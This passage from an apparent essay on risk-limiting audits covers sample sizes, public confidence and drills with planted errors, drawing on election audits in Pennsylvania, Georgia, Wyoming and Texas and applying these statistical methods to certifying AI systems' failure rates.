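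AI testers should count preparation time when choosing a method. With a 5% threshold and one minute per human label, a perfect automated grader reduces the average sample from 247 items to 135 for a system that fails on 2% of items, which saves less than two hours of labelling. For a system that fails on 4%, it saves about 38 hours. If exporting the records, committing to the grader's labels and matching them to outputs takes a working week, the simpler polling test takes less time overall for the first system and about the same time for the second.

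The calculation changes for a tester who expects to run many audits, because she can reuse the software and the record format. Pennsylvania piloted its audits for three years and has held one statewide after every primary and general election since November 2022. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 Primary* (2026) calls the one in May 2026 its eighth. Much of the preparation is presumably routine by now.

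### Whether audits reassure the public

Officials often justify audits as a way to increase confidence in elections. Raffensperger told WSB-TV that Georgia's 2026 audits weren't really needed, because the election had been clean and secure, but that he wanted the public to be sure. A Wyoming county clerk said the hand count would give people much more confidence. Other clerks told Wyoming Public Radio that they had heard no feedback about it.

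None of this measures an audit's effect. A University of Wyoming survey found that 84% of respondents expected votes in their state and county to be counted accurately, and one clerk hoped the hand count would raise that figure. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the survey, preferably with a comparison group that had not heard about the audit.

In Texas, some people rejected the audit before it produced a result. Radcliffe quotes the former television correspondent Lara Logan, who called it "worse than useless" and wanted officials to check every paper ballot. The activist Joe Oltmann, who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit". Both objected to sampling itself, so a lower risk limit probably wouldn't persuade them. Oltmann also asked officials to publish every chain-of-custody record. Appel and Stark recommend something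 similar, for different reasons.

Cris Feldman, an election lawyer who has defended Democratic candidates, didn't expect the Texas audit to change the result. He told Houston Public Media that the more important question was whether people in office would respect its findings. Statistical evidence can't guarantee that they will, and a regulator who certifies AI systems should expect the same difficulty, particularly if the public already distrusts the company or the regulator. Where privacy and security allow, publishing the sampled items and their grades after the audit would at least let sceptics look for mistakes themselves.

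### What a record of confirmed results can't show

Every completed audit in the table confirmed the reported winners, which is good evidence that the machines counted well. We can't infer much from this about whether the audits would have caught a wrong result, because officials who approved every outcome without checking would have the same record.

To show from experience alone that their audits confirm fewer than 5% of wrong outcomes, officials would need to audit 59 contests with the wrong reported winner and catch all 59, according to the zero-failure formula. If one contest in 100 has the wrong reported winner, they would have to audit about 5,900 contests to find 59 such cases, while Pennsylvania has held only nine statewide audits.

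The mathematical proof fills this gap for the statistical part of the audit, as long as its assumptions hold. It doesn't cover a software bug, an incomplete manifest, or an official who quietly adjusts a hand count to match the machine. To test for those faults, officials could alter a copy of the machine totals so that the wrong candidate leads, give it to counties as a drill, and see whether the procedure ends in a full count.

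AI testers can do this much more easily, since they can make as many bad systems as they like. A tester could mix known failures into a set of stored outputs until the failure rate is 10%, then send the set through the whole process, from log export to final score. With a 5% threshold, a risk limit of 5% and an assumed rate of 2%, BRAVO would certify such a system less than once in 15,000 attempts, so a single certificate would be strong evidence of a fault in the process.

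The planted failures have to resemble real ones. If they are all obvious, the graders will catch them, and the tester will learn nothing about the subtle failures graders are most likely to miss. The people running the process also shouldn't know which set is the drill, because they may check it more carefully than an ordinary one.
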